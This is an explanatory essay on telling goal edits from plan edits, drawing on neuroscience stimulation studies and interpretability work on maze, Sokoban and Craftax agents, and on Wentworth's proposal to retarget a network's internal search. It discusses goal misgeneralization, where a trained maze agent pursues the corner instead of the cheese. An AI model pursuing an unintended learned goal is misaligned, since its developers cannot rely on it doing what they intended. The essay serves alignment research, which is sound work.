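The stimulation may instead have made the rat more ready to act on any attractive thing nearby. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* similarly interprets the electrodes' effects as "wanting" for a variety of natural rewards, since stimulation that rats didn't have to work for could make them eat, drink, mate or care for young. Rats would also work to turn the current on. This was a problem for the theory that hunger is an unpleasant state that animals try to end, because a rat shouldn't work to make itself hungrier.

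But the switch from eating to drinking doesn't completely rule out hunger. An electrode excites many kinds of cells around its tip, so it might have produced both hunger and thirst, with hunger stronger until the food disappeared. In that case, the stimulation would have strengthened several goals at once.

The same test would work on the self-driving car. With the edit still on, a researcher could remove the bakery from the map and leave another bakery across town. If the edit gave the car the goal of reaching a bakery, the car should drive to the other one. If it parks at the florist's next door, the edit may only have made it more likely to stop at shops. The researcher should also run a similar test on the unedited car, removing its station and leaving another farther away, to check whether that car also stops at whatever is closest.

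### Making mice work for food

Modern methods can stimulate one kind of cell at a time. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), Chen, Lin and colleagues used light to stimulate AgRP neurons, which become more active when a mouse goes without food. These neurons normally become less active within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before its first bite. Chen and colleagues therefore stimulated them for an hour with no food present, then switched the light off before testing the mice.

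The mice had already learned to press a lever for food pellets, and each pellet now required more presses than the last. After the stimulation, well-fed mice pressed the food lever 223 times on average and an inactive lever 28 times. Without stimulation, they pressed very little. The light was off during the test, so it couldn't have driven the movements directly, and general restlessness should have raised pressing on both levers. Mice whose neurons didn't respond to light didn't show this effect.

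One minute of stimulation raised the amount the mice ate over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off after about half an hour of stimulation, and delaying the food by 30 minutes reduced it only modestly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons cause a lasting increase in how rewarding food is.

Switching off an edit before the test won't work for every system. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons while water was available, mice licked the spout 508 times, compared with 3 times without stimulation. An hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. If they had tested thirst only with the stimulation off, they might have concluded that these neurons played no role in it. An edit to a network's activations may likewise have to stay on during the test.

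The lever results are better evidence of hunger than eating alone would be, but the pressing could still be a trained habit that hunger strengthens. Outcome devaluation would help settle this, as would switching which lever delivers food. The mice already wanted food to some extent, so the stimulation probably strengthened an existing goal. The laser gave the flies a new target, but they could reach it just by turning, whereas the mice had to press a lever to get food.

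## Attraction to a place in a maze-solving network

The route to a target in a maze often starts by leading away from it, so an edit that gives an agent a new destination has to work with what the agent has learned about walls. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported making such an edit by changing one number inside a trained neural network. A simulated mouse then walked past a piece of cheese to a place they had chosen.

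The team believed it was the first to locate the representation of a goal inside a trained network that chooses actions. Others had come close. The team's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), credits Hilton and colleagues with blinding a game-playing agent to particular objects, and Li and colleagues with changing a network's predicted moves in the board game Othello by editing its internal representation of the board.

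### A mouse with two attractions

At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. It has 3.5 million weights and no memory of earlier steps. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which they always put somewhere in the top-right block of 5 by 5 squares.

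Mini and colleagues put the cheese in other places. The mouse, which always starts at the bottom left, sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In some mazes it went to neither.

To find out what decides between the two, they studied about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes nearly 40% of the errors. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when each of these distances was short:

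- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, the model's accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. In one maze in the blog post, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

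The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so this distance shouldn't matter once the number of steps to the cheese is accounted for. The two distances are closely correlated, and Mini and colleagues are less confident about the effect of the straight-line distance than about the effect of the number of steps. If the effect is real, the cheese attracts the mouse partly by being close to it in the image, regardless of how long the walk is.

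The attraction to the corner might be just a habit of going up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on the same network. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80%, which fits either explanation. They then built a maze in which the mouse could go up or left, and going left shortened its route to the corner by one step, even though it brought the mouse no closer in a straight line. The network gave "left" a probability of 96%.

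That is one choice in one maze, but it is the right kind of test, because a constant push upward would have produced the opposite result. Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse goes to the corner as a way of reaching the cheese. When they started it in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, the probability of moving left, toward the cheese, was below 10%. So the corner seems to attract the mouse independently of the cheese.

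*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) studied the network's last convolutional layer and found many groups of activations that simply favour one direction, such as up or right. The favoured direction leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right block, but often leads to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. On this account, the network adds up the pushes toward the cheese and toward the corner, and the mouse goes whichever way has the larger total.

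Permanently strengthening one of these late "up" signals would be a bias edit, since it would favour going up in every maze. Mini and colleagues made their edits about halfway through the network, before it has computed which way to move.

### Moving the cheese signal

Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. In channel 55, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese this way.

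They tested these channels by activation patching, replacing the activations in all 11 with those from a maze with different walls. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the patch should affect the mouse only when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese.

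A further comparison used 11 other channels, picked at random, as a control. The figures are the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the donor's cheese increased the effect only for the channels that track the cheese. The difference was smaller than the researchers expected, but an average over the whole maze can be small even when there is a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

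For their best-known edit, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and let the network finish its calculation as usual. When the edit worked, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The match is approximate because the maze can be 25 squares wide and the channel is 16 activations wide, so each activation covers about one and a half squares in each direction.

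The edit often failed when the target was far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. In some mazes the most likely path didn't change at all. The team hadn't counted successes, but in the discussion under the blog post, one member guessed from experience that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

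### How often the mouse takes the right path

The Mini and colleagues paper later replaced such guesses with a measure called normalised path probability. Each maze has exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The researchers take the probability of each correct move along the path from the start to the target, multiply these probabilities together, and take the root that matches the number of steps:

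path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose the target is three steps away and the mouse makes the correct moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product is 0.243 and its cube root is 0.62. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable, since a mouse with a 0.62 chance of moving correctly at every step would score 0.62 on a path of any length.

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 13-by-13 mazes, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and averaged the scores. The average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Placing real cheese on the target square, with the network unedited, worked better than either edit, and they conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they didn't find.

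These scores are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, and 0.695 would raise this to 2.6%. The mouse may well arrive more often, because it can take a wrong turn and come back, which the measure doesn't count. The measure also doesn't require the mouse to stop at the target, so a square on the usual route to the corner can get a high score just because the mouse passes through it.

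The edited network therefore has to be compared with the unedited one. The unedited network's scores are also highest near the route to the corner, so part of the 0.647 would be there without any edit. Mini and colleagues divided the edited network's score for each square by the unedited network's score for the same square. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner, so the edit made the mouse more likely to head for its target even when the target was far from that route.

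But raising a square's score doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse will reach it. If an edit doubled a square's score from 0.1 to 0.2, the mouse would still have only about a one in ten million chance of walking a ten-step path directly to it. In the experiments, the edited scores fell from about 0.9 for squares on the route to the corner to less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that route.

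### Vectors that work in only one direction

Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors for both attractions. For the cheese vector, they recorded all 32,768 activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the picture and once without, and subtracted the second set from the first. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. The subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detects rather than its goal.

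Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect didn't come from disturbance alone. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

The top-right vector had the opposite asymmetry. The researchers altered a maze so that the mouse could get farther into the corner, then subtracted the activations for the altered maze from those for the original. Adding the resulting vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Turner, who supervised the project, found that the vector worked in a range of mazes and could be combined with the cheese vector. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore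 the cheese and go to the corner.

Subtracting a push applied at the point of choice, like the one that added 8 to the agent's log odds in the ring-shaped corridor, should lower the log odds by the same amount that adding it raises them. The asymmetry could therefore be a sign that the vectors act on something earlier in the calculation, which later layers don't use proportionally.

But Mini and colleagues compared raw probabilities, which can hide a shift in log odds. At most decision squares the mouse already favours the cheese, so adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector may not have been able to change the probabilities much. Mazes in which the mouse normally ignores the cheese would make a better test, because both edits could change the probabilities more there. If the edits still had no effect on the log odds, the asymmetry would be real.

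### An agent with four possible targets

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* prompted a similar study of a more complicated game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. When the agent was then placed in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem.

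Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. This looks like good evidence of a goal edit. The added number is the same everywhere in the layer, so it contains no information about where the green key is, and the network would have to get the key's location from the picture.

That argument works only if the green key changes arms between trials. The author reports varying the objects' positions within each arm. If the green key was always in the left arm, for example, a push to the left would have produced the same result. The researcher would need to swap the arms to rule this out.

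The author did swap the objects when testing another edit, which set the activations for one region of the maze to zero. The agent then avoided that region whichever object was in it, although nothing blocked its way. So this edit changed how attractive the place itself was. The author also cautions that adding a constant may redirect the agent through a different pathway from the one the network normally uses to choose a target.

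### Did the edit change a goal?

The best evidence that the edit in the cheese maze changes a goal is that it produces different moves in different places. The researchers set the same activation to +5.5 at every step, but the mouse goes up at one junction and left at another, as the walls require. A constant drift, like that of the north-east robot, would leave the mouse stuck in a dead end. The later layers seem to use the edited number as a location and combine it with information about the walls.

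The edit succeeds less often on squares far from the route to the corner, which is evidence against a complete change of goal. If the chosen square had become the mouse's only target, its distance from that route would matter less. But real cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner, so the original goal partly explains this weakness. The fairest comparison is with real cheese on the same square. The edit draws the mouse there less often than cheese does, but more often than no edit, which suggests that it moved part of the attraction to cheese and left the attraction to the corner in place.

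Much of the evidence also fits a directional bias. The edited activation might pull the mouse in a straight line toward the target, while the network's general skill at following corridors gets it through the maze. In a corridor, the mouse can only go on or turn back, so reaching a target may depend on just a few choices at junctions. If the correct branch usually starts in the direction of the target, a straight-line pull will often lead the mouse into it. Straight-line distance also appears to affect how strongly cheese attracts the mouse, which makes this explanation more plausible.

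Researchers could test whether the edit changes a goal or adds a straight-line pull in the existing network by looking only at junctions where the correct branch first leads away from the target. A straight-line pull should lower the log odds of taking that branch, while a goal edit should raise them. Trim and Grayston's 96% left turn is this kind of result for the corner. A similar result for the edited activation across many mazes would be much stronger evidence than an average over all squares.

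The way the mazes and the network work leaves two other questions open. The mazes contain no loops, so the mouse has only one route to any square. If a researcher blocks that route, the target becomes unreachable, and she can't find out whether the mouse would take another. She can only vary the route between mazes.

The network also has no memory, and the researchers reapply the edit at every step. If someone moved the mouse to a different square, it might well head for the target again, but the edit would still be supplying the target at every step. The same is true of the unedited mouse, since the picture shows it the cheese at each step. Neither mouse can therefore show that a system holds on to a target by itself.

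### The missing experiment

A better experiment would use mazes with loops. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a suitable layout, a grid with two routes from the start to a single goal. Its edits are meant to change which route the agent prefers, so they are plan edits. To test for a goal edit, a researcher would instead change the target and check whether the agent picks the right route to it.

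Suppose the mouse stands at a junction eight squares below the target square. The left-hand corridor leads up to the target in eight steps. The right-hand corridor starts downward and comes round to the target in sixteen. With both open, the edited mouse should go left, whether it has a new goal or only a straight-line pull toward the target. The researcher then puts a wall across the left-hand corridor just below the target. If the edit changed the goal, the mouse should take the long way round. If the edit only added a pull, the mouse will go up the left-hand corridor and stop at the wall.

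The network Mini and colleagues used was trained only on mazes without loops, so the researcher would have to train a new network on mazes with loops, varying the cheese's location across the whole maze. Varying the location would also weaken the attraction to the corner, which would otherwise compete with the edit. She should then put real cheese on the target square and check that the unedited mouse takes the long route when the short one is blocked.

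The researcher should repeat the test with the maze mirrored, in case the mouse prefers one side, and with no edit and no cheese, to see where it goes by default. She could also use a control based on *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which some mazes contain a distractor, an object that looks different from the goal and has no effect on the reward. She could record the activations that the goal and the distractor each produce on the target square, then patch each set separately into a maze where that square is empty. If both attract the mouse equally, it is responding to any conspicuous object, not specifically to the one it learned to seek.

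To find out whether an agent can keep a new target, she would need a network with memory. She could apply the edit for the first five steps, switch it off, and see whether the mouse keeps going. She could also block the short route after the edit ends and see whether the mouse still takes the long one. For comparison, she could show an unedited mouse real cheese for five steps and then remove it. If the unedited mouse keeps heading for where the cheese was, but the edited mouse turns back as soon as the edit stops, the edit gave the agent a destination but not a lasting goal.

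## Goals, plans and the search that connects them

A self-driving car will take streets it has never used if we change its destination or tell it to avoid motorways. Telling it to avoid motorways edits only the plan, because the destination stays the same. We have to know the intended destination to recognise a plan edit.

An edit to a goal is harder to tell from an edit to a plan when one goal serves another. Suppose a self-driving car has to collect a parcel from a depot on its way to the station, and an edit sends it to a different depot. The car seems to have a new destination if we watch only the first half of the trip, but the whole trip shows a new way of getting a parcel to the station. A researcher can test which description fits by putting the parcel in the boot before the car sets off. If the car was going to the depot only for the parcel, it will now drive straight to the station.

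The car can skip the depot for that reason only if it has some process for working out which actions lead to which outcomes. A goal edit depends on the same process, because a new goal has no effect unless the system can find a way to reach it. Researchers have found such a process in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares, called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the rules or a procedure for looking ahead.

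They trained two sets of probes on its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, and they predicted much better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding activations from neighbouring positions hardly helped, so the network apparently stores the future of each square at the matching position.

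The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. They often contain mistakes, mostly in the agent's walks between pushes, but the network nearly always corrects them later.

The arrows could still be a forecast of what the agent is about to do out of habit, so Bush and colleagues looked at how they change before the agent moves. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and the researchers could read the probes after every pass. In one hand-made level, the arrows at first showed a box being pushed down into a corridor that led to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could never have got behind it to finish the push. Over the next few passes, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked.

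In another experiment, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation. Over those rounds, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. Nothing on the board had changed, so the improvement must have come from the calculation. The extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same point in training as the probes began to work well.

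Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during a game, which never happens in ordinary Sokoban. In some levels a new wall blocked the obvious route for a box, and in others a wall vanished and opened a better one. The agent formed plans that suited the new layout in both cases. It even formed plans for the boxes when the researchers had removed the agent from the board.

This is the test of Romeo and the wall, except that we can also see the plan. An agent that only reacted to the latest picture might also turn away from a new wall, but here the arrows change along whole routes, including squares the agent won't reach for many moves. These illustrative examples use levels designed to make the plans easy to see. They are good evidence that the agent can revise a plan, but they don't show how reliably it does so.

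### How the search works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in another network of the same design. Its activations form 96 grids, or channels, and 59 of them hold the plan. A high value at some position in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. The network builds its plan in four steps:

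- Start: it marks possible moves next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
- Extend: the marks spread a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They continue in a straight line where they can and turn where they can't.
- Prune: a wall produces a negative value at the end of a path. This value travels back along the path and weakens it, which lets an alternative grow.
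- Choose: where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

To test the third step, the researchers forced the values at some walls to be positive. The network no longer abandoned the blocked path, and its plan ran through the wall.

They also erased what the channels had carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The comparison is slightly uneven because there are more plan channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

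Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan channels don't record the length of a route, even though training penalized the agent 0.1 points for every move. The agent tends to take the shorter path because the marks spreading along it connect the box and the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A preference that looks like part of what an agent values can therefore be a by-product of how its search runs, and an edit can reverse the preference without changing what the agent values.

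Another of their edits let the network maintain longer plans without changing its goal or its preferred route. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. If an edited agent starts reaching a distant target, a researcher should check whether the edit only improved its search. If so, the agent should also get better at reaching its old targets.

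### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues used their probes to change the agent's plan. They built levels that offered a short and a long path, 25 for walking to the boxes and 25 for pushing one box to a target. They then reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short path.

The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" at positions along the short path. They also added a vector at the first square of the long path, for the direction that led along it. They repeated the first edit at every move, but stopped making the second once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long path.

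| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which were about as long as the real ones, worked surprisingly often, possibly because any large disturbance along the short path can break the plan there and leave the long path as the only complete one. Their success rate also varied widely between sets. For the agent's path, the standard deviation across the five random sets was between 33 and 38 percentage points. The weakest result is for the box's path at the first layer, where the real vectors beat the random ones by only 25 points.

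The agent still pushed every box onto a target, so its goal hadn't changed. A directional bias also explains the successes poorly. The researchers chose a direction for each level but applied it only at the start of the long path, so the agent had to find the rest of the path and finish the puzzle itself. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows also moved to the long path, as we'd expect if the edit acted on the plan and the plan then guided the moves.

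The edit could also have worked by creating a false belief. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, walls put negative values into the same channels that hold the plan, so marking a square "never" may affect the search much as a wall would. That would be more like telling the car that a road is closed than telling it to avoid the road. A probe for wall locations could help distinguish the two. If it still shows the short path as open while the agent plans around it, the edit probably changed only the plan.

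To test a goal edit in Sokoban, a researcher would have to make the agent push boxes somewhere other than the targets, then check whether its search found a way to do it. This is difficult because the agent has only ever had one kind of goal. To redirect a search toward any goal we choose, we would need a system whose search can accept different goals.

### The proposal to retarget the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed using such a search to align an AI system, that is, to make it pursue what its developers intend. The proposal rests on two premises:

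- The system has formed an internal concept of something that would make a good target, such as what its user intends. This is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts.
- Training has produced a retargetable search, a general process inside the system that finds means to whatever target it receives.

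If both hold, and researchers can read the network well enough, they can find the concept and then the search, and rewire the search or set its input so that the concept becomes its target.

In the car, this would mean finding the network's representation of the bakery and writing it into the destination of its route planner. The result would be a goal edit in the full sense. The planner would work out the turns, detours and fuel stops from the new destination, so the researchers wouldn't have to specify them.

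Wentworth claims that retargeting a network's search would completely remove the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system pursues a different target from the one its training was meant to instil. Researchers would still have to choose the right target. He expects "what the user intends" to be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". He also thinks researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

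Many readers misunderstood what Wentworth meant by search, and he explained it a few days later in a second post, *What's General-Purpose Search*. A general-purpose search takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. It can break a problem into smaller ones instead of listing complete plans and testing each in turn. For example, someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle can first work out how to reach San Francisco, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A system that works this way has to keep giving its search new goals. Wentworth argues that one search that can take different goals uses less of a network than a separate procedure for every goal, and that training favours compact solutions.

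The Sokoban networks are evidence for part of the second premise. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that theirs is the first clear example of a trained agent that pursues a goal by internal search, which the premise requires. However, the search is built from the geometry of pushing boxes on a grid. It works for targets anywhere on the board and on some boards unlike those the network trained on, but nobody has shown that it works for a different kind of goal.

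### What if the shortcuts suit only the old target?

In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave two reasons to doubt the premise of a retargetable search. It is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he gives it a low probability to begin with, and he finds the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thinks that training selects strongly for efficiency, and a broad search takes a lot of computation. A network can't compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the main task is coming up with good candidates.

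Suppose the car's network proposes ten routes and a second part picks the best one. If all ten routes lead to the station, changing the second part's target to the bakery will still send the car to the station, by whichever route passes closest to the bakery. This would look like a weak new goal to an observer who counts moves toward the bakery, but the edit didn't change the part that proposes routes.

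Shah applied the same point to A*, a standard method of finding routes. It scores each junction by adding two numbers:

score = distance travelled to get there + estimated distance still to go

It then explores the lowest-scoring junction first. Suppose junctions X and Y are both 3 km from the start. X is 4 km from the station and 7 km from the bakery, while Y is 8 km from the station and 2 km from the bakery.

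| | Score of X | Score of Y | Explored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is the station | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 | X |
| Target is the bakery, new estimates | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Y |
| Target is the bakery, old estimates | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 | X |

In the last row, an edit has changed the target but not the estimates, so the search starts toward the station. It would still find the bakery if it had enough time to work through the map, but not if it had time for only a few junctions. Shah concluded that a researcher would have to change the estimates as well as the target, and that it is unclear how to do this when the estimates are highly specialised.

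Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own estimates. In a maze, we can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance, which is easy to calculate between any two points. This is called relaxation, because it drops some of the constraints. He added that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. Straight-line distance is useful on a road map wherever we are going.

That reply works for A* on a map, where changing the target automatically changes the estimates, but it is less clear that trained networks work this way. Shah asked why training wouldn't fill a system with shortcuts suited to its ultimate goal if it only ever has one. Wentworth answered that he meant a system that repeatedly calls its search on smaller problems, and that researchers should replace only the target of the outermost call so that the system could still set its own intermediate targets.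 Shah accepted that a trained system might be built like this and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it were. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that changing a system's goal could make it perform much worse. Stockfish combines a search with specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If we changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but those methods and its tables of solved endings would be useless. On this view, the retargeted system would have the new goal but be bad at achieving it. It might then lose out to systems trained for their goals from the start.

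Wentworth largely accepted that many tasks favour specialised methods, but replied that the systems most likely to pose an extreme risk are general ones. The critic answered that a general system needn't be equally good at everything. People, for example, are general problem-solvers, but they are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron.

People are the best evidence for Wentworth's view, since they can find a way to do almost any job we give them. He described a colleague who had built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah doubted that we could retarget an adult's search even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought that we basically could, but conceded that most people mostly act on stored solutions and use the search little. An edit to the search's target would then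 leave much of what a person does unchanged, just as devaluing a food has no effect on a rat that presses a lever out of habit.

The disagreement is partly about what to call search. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest, and that we have very little idea which ones neural networks learn. Testing what an edited system does with more time is easier than settling that question. If an edit changed the target of a search but left its shortcuts suited to the old target, extra rounds of calculation should help the system reach the new one. If the edit only added a constant push toward certain actions, there is no reason to expect extra rounds to help. Researchers can run this kind of test on the Sokoban agent by making it wait before it moves.

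### Looking for goals in a Minecraft-like game

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to retarget a small agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The agent earns rewards for a long series of achievements rather than for reaching a single final goal. Many achievements depend on others. For example, the agent needs wood to make a crafting table, which it then needs to make a pickaxe. The author hoped that such a game would encourage the agent to develop one general planning ability and aim it at different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

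The author first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations by training probes to predict its next achievement, the next kind of item it would gather, the next item it would make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw input. Anyone who can see the surroundings and what the agent is carrying can often tell what it ought to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors didn't make it pursue other goals.

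The author takes this to mean that the agent doesn't explicitly represent these goals, but the probes alone can't establish that. If the next goal is nearly always obvious from the screen, a probe on the raw input will do well whether or not the network also stores the goal, so a probe on the network has little room to do better. The contrast with Sokoban is still informative, because there the probes on the network clearly did better than those on the board. A stronger test in Craftax would use only moments when the same screen could lead to several different next steps.

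The failure of steering is better evidence, but a probe's vector can predict a goal without being what the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. The probes for the agent's own movement could change its next action as intended 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for direct edits to the channels. So the Craftax agent may have a goal representation that these vectors missed.

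### Transplanting a new pursuit

The second approach worked on the weights. The author took the trained agent and retrained copies of it for 50 million steps, each with a different reward. There were twelve rewards:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava

The retraining penalised changes to the weights so that most would hardly move. The author then found the weights that had changed most in each copy, transplanted only those into the original agent, and measured its reward over 1,000 games.

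Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained copy's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well as the copy. The agent had no further training after the transplant, so the transplanted weights must have caused the new behaviour.

The weights also seem to be specific to each pursuit. When the author repeated the retraining five times with the same reward but different game worlds, many of the weights that changed most were the same each time, whereas five random selections would have had almost none in common. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which calls for similar skills. When the author transplanted the weights for two pursuits together, the agent usually pursued both.

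This score could reflect either a successful change of goal or just a set of responses. An agent that wants dead cows and an agent that hits any cow it sees will both kill a lot of cows.

The tasks that take several steps are more suggestive of a goal. To make torches, the agent has to collect wood and coal and bring them to a crafting table, so an agent that makes many torches is doing things that are useful only as means. But the original agent had already learned most of these actions, because making torches earns a reward in the normal game. Fifty million steps of retraining could then have strengthened each response in the chain. In that case, the edited agent would only be carrying out a sequence it had learned in training.

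### Goal-conditioned reflexes

The author concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that researchers can at least partly redirect, but shows no sign of long-range reasoning that they could aim at a new goal. On this view, each response is tied to a particular goal, and a situation triggers it directly. When coal is in view, for example, some part of the network makes the agent more likely to walk up and mine it. The transplant for gathering coal would strengthen that part relative to the others. Since the agent learned these responses, they are closer to habits than to the reflexes of a headless frog.

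Two findings support this reading. The probes showed no sign that the agent was tracking a goal beyond what was in its input. The author also found separate sets of weights for separate pursuits, and no common set that could be directed at any target. To make the agent hunt cows, for example, the author needed weights from a copy trained to do that. The author suggests that agents built on language models may not have this limitation, because they have learned from so much text that they may already have goals concerning almost anything.

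Neither reason rules out the other interpretation, and the author calls the results inconclusive. The transplanted weights might instead estimate how good each action is for a particular goal. Changing them would then strengthen one of the agent's existing goals, as stimulating hunger neurons probably did in mice. Separate storage doesn't settle the question either, since a system could store its goals separately and still use one search to pursue them all.

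Long-range retargeting would have shown up in situations that the retraining hadn't covered. We can describe three such tests for an agent with transplanted weights:

- A head start: the agent normally has to make a stone pickaxe before it can mine iron. Give it the pickaxe at the beginning. If it wants iron, it should go straight to the iron. If it is running through a chain of habits, it may gather wood and stone for a second pickaxe.
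- A barrier: put coal in view on the far side of a stretch of water, with stone available only in the opposite direction. An agent that plans should turn away from the coal, collect stone, build a crossing and come back. An agent that just approaches coal will go to the water's edge.
- An unfamiliar end: use what the agent already represents to give it a target that never earned it a reward, such as a crafting table beside lava, without retraining it for that target.

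The head start test is the easiest to run, but an agent can pass it without planning, because it may have learned to make a pickaxe only when it isn't carrying one. The barrier test is harder to pass without planning, provided that no coal lay across water during the retraining. The agent may have learned to gather stone and to place it on water, but it would have to combine these steps to reach the coal. The unfamiliar end test is closest to what Wentworth proposed, since it requires a search that can use a target from outside the agent's history.

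The researcher should first check that the original agent passes the barrier test for something that already earns it a reward. If it doesn't, the agent may have no long-range search that a transplant could redirect.

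## Changing what a system wants and changing what it believes

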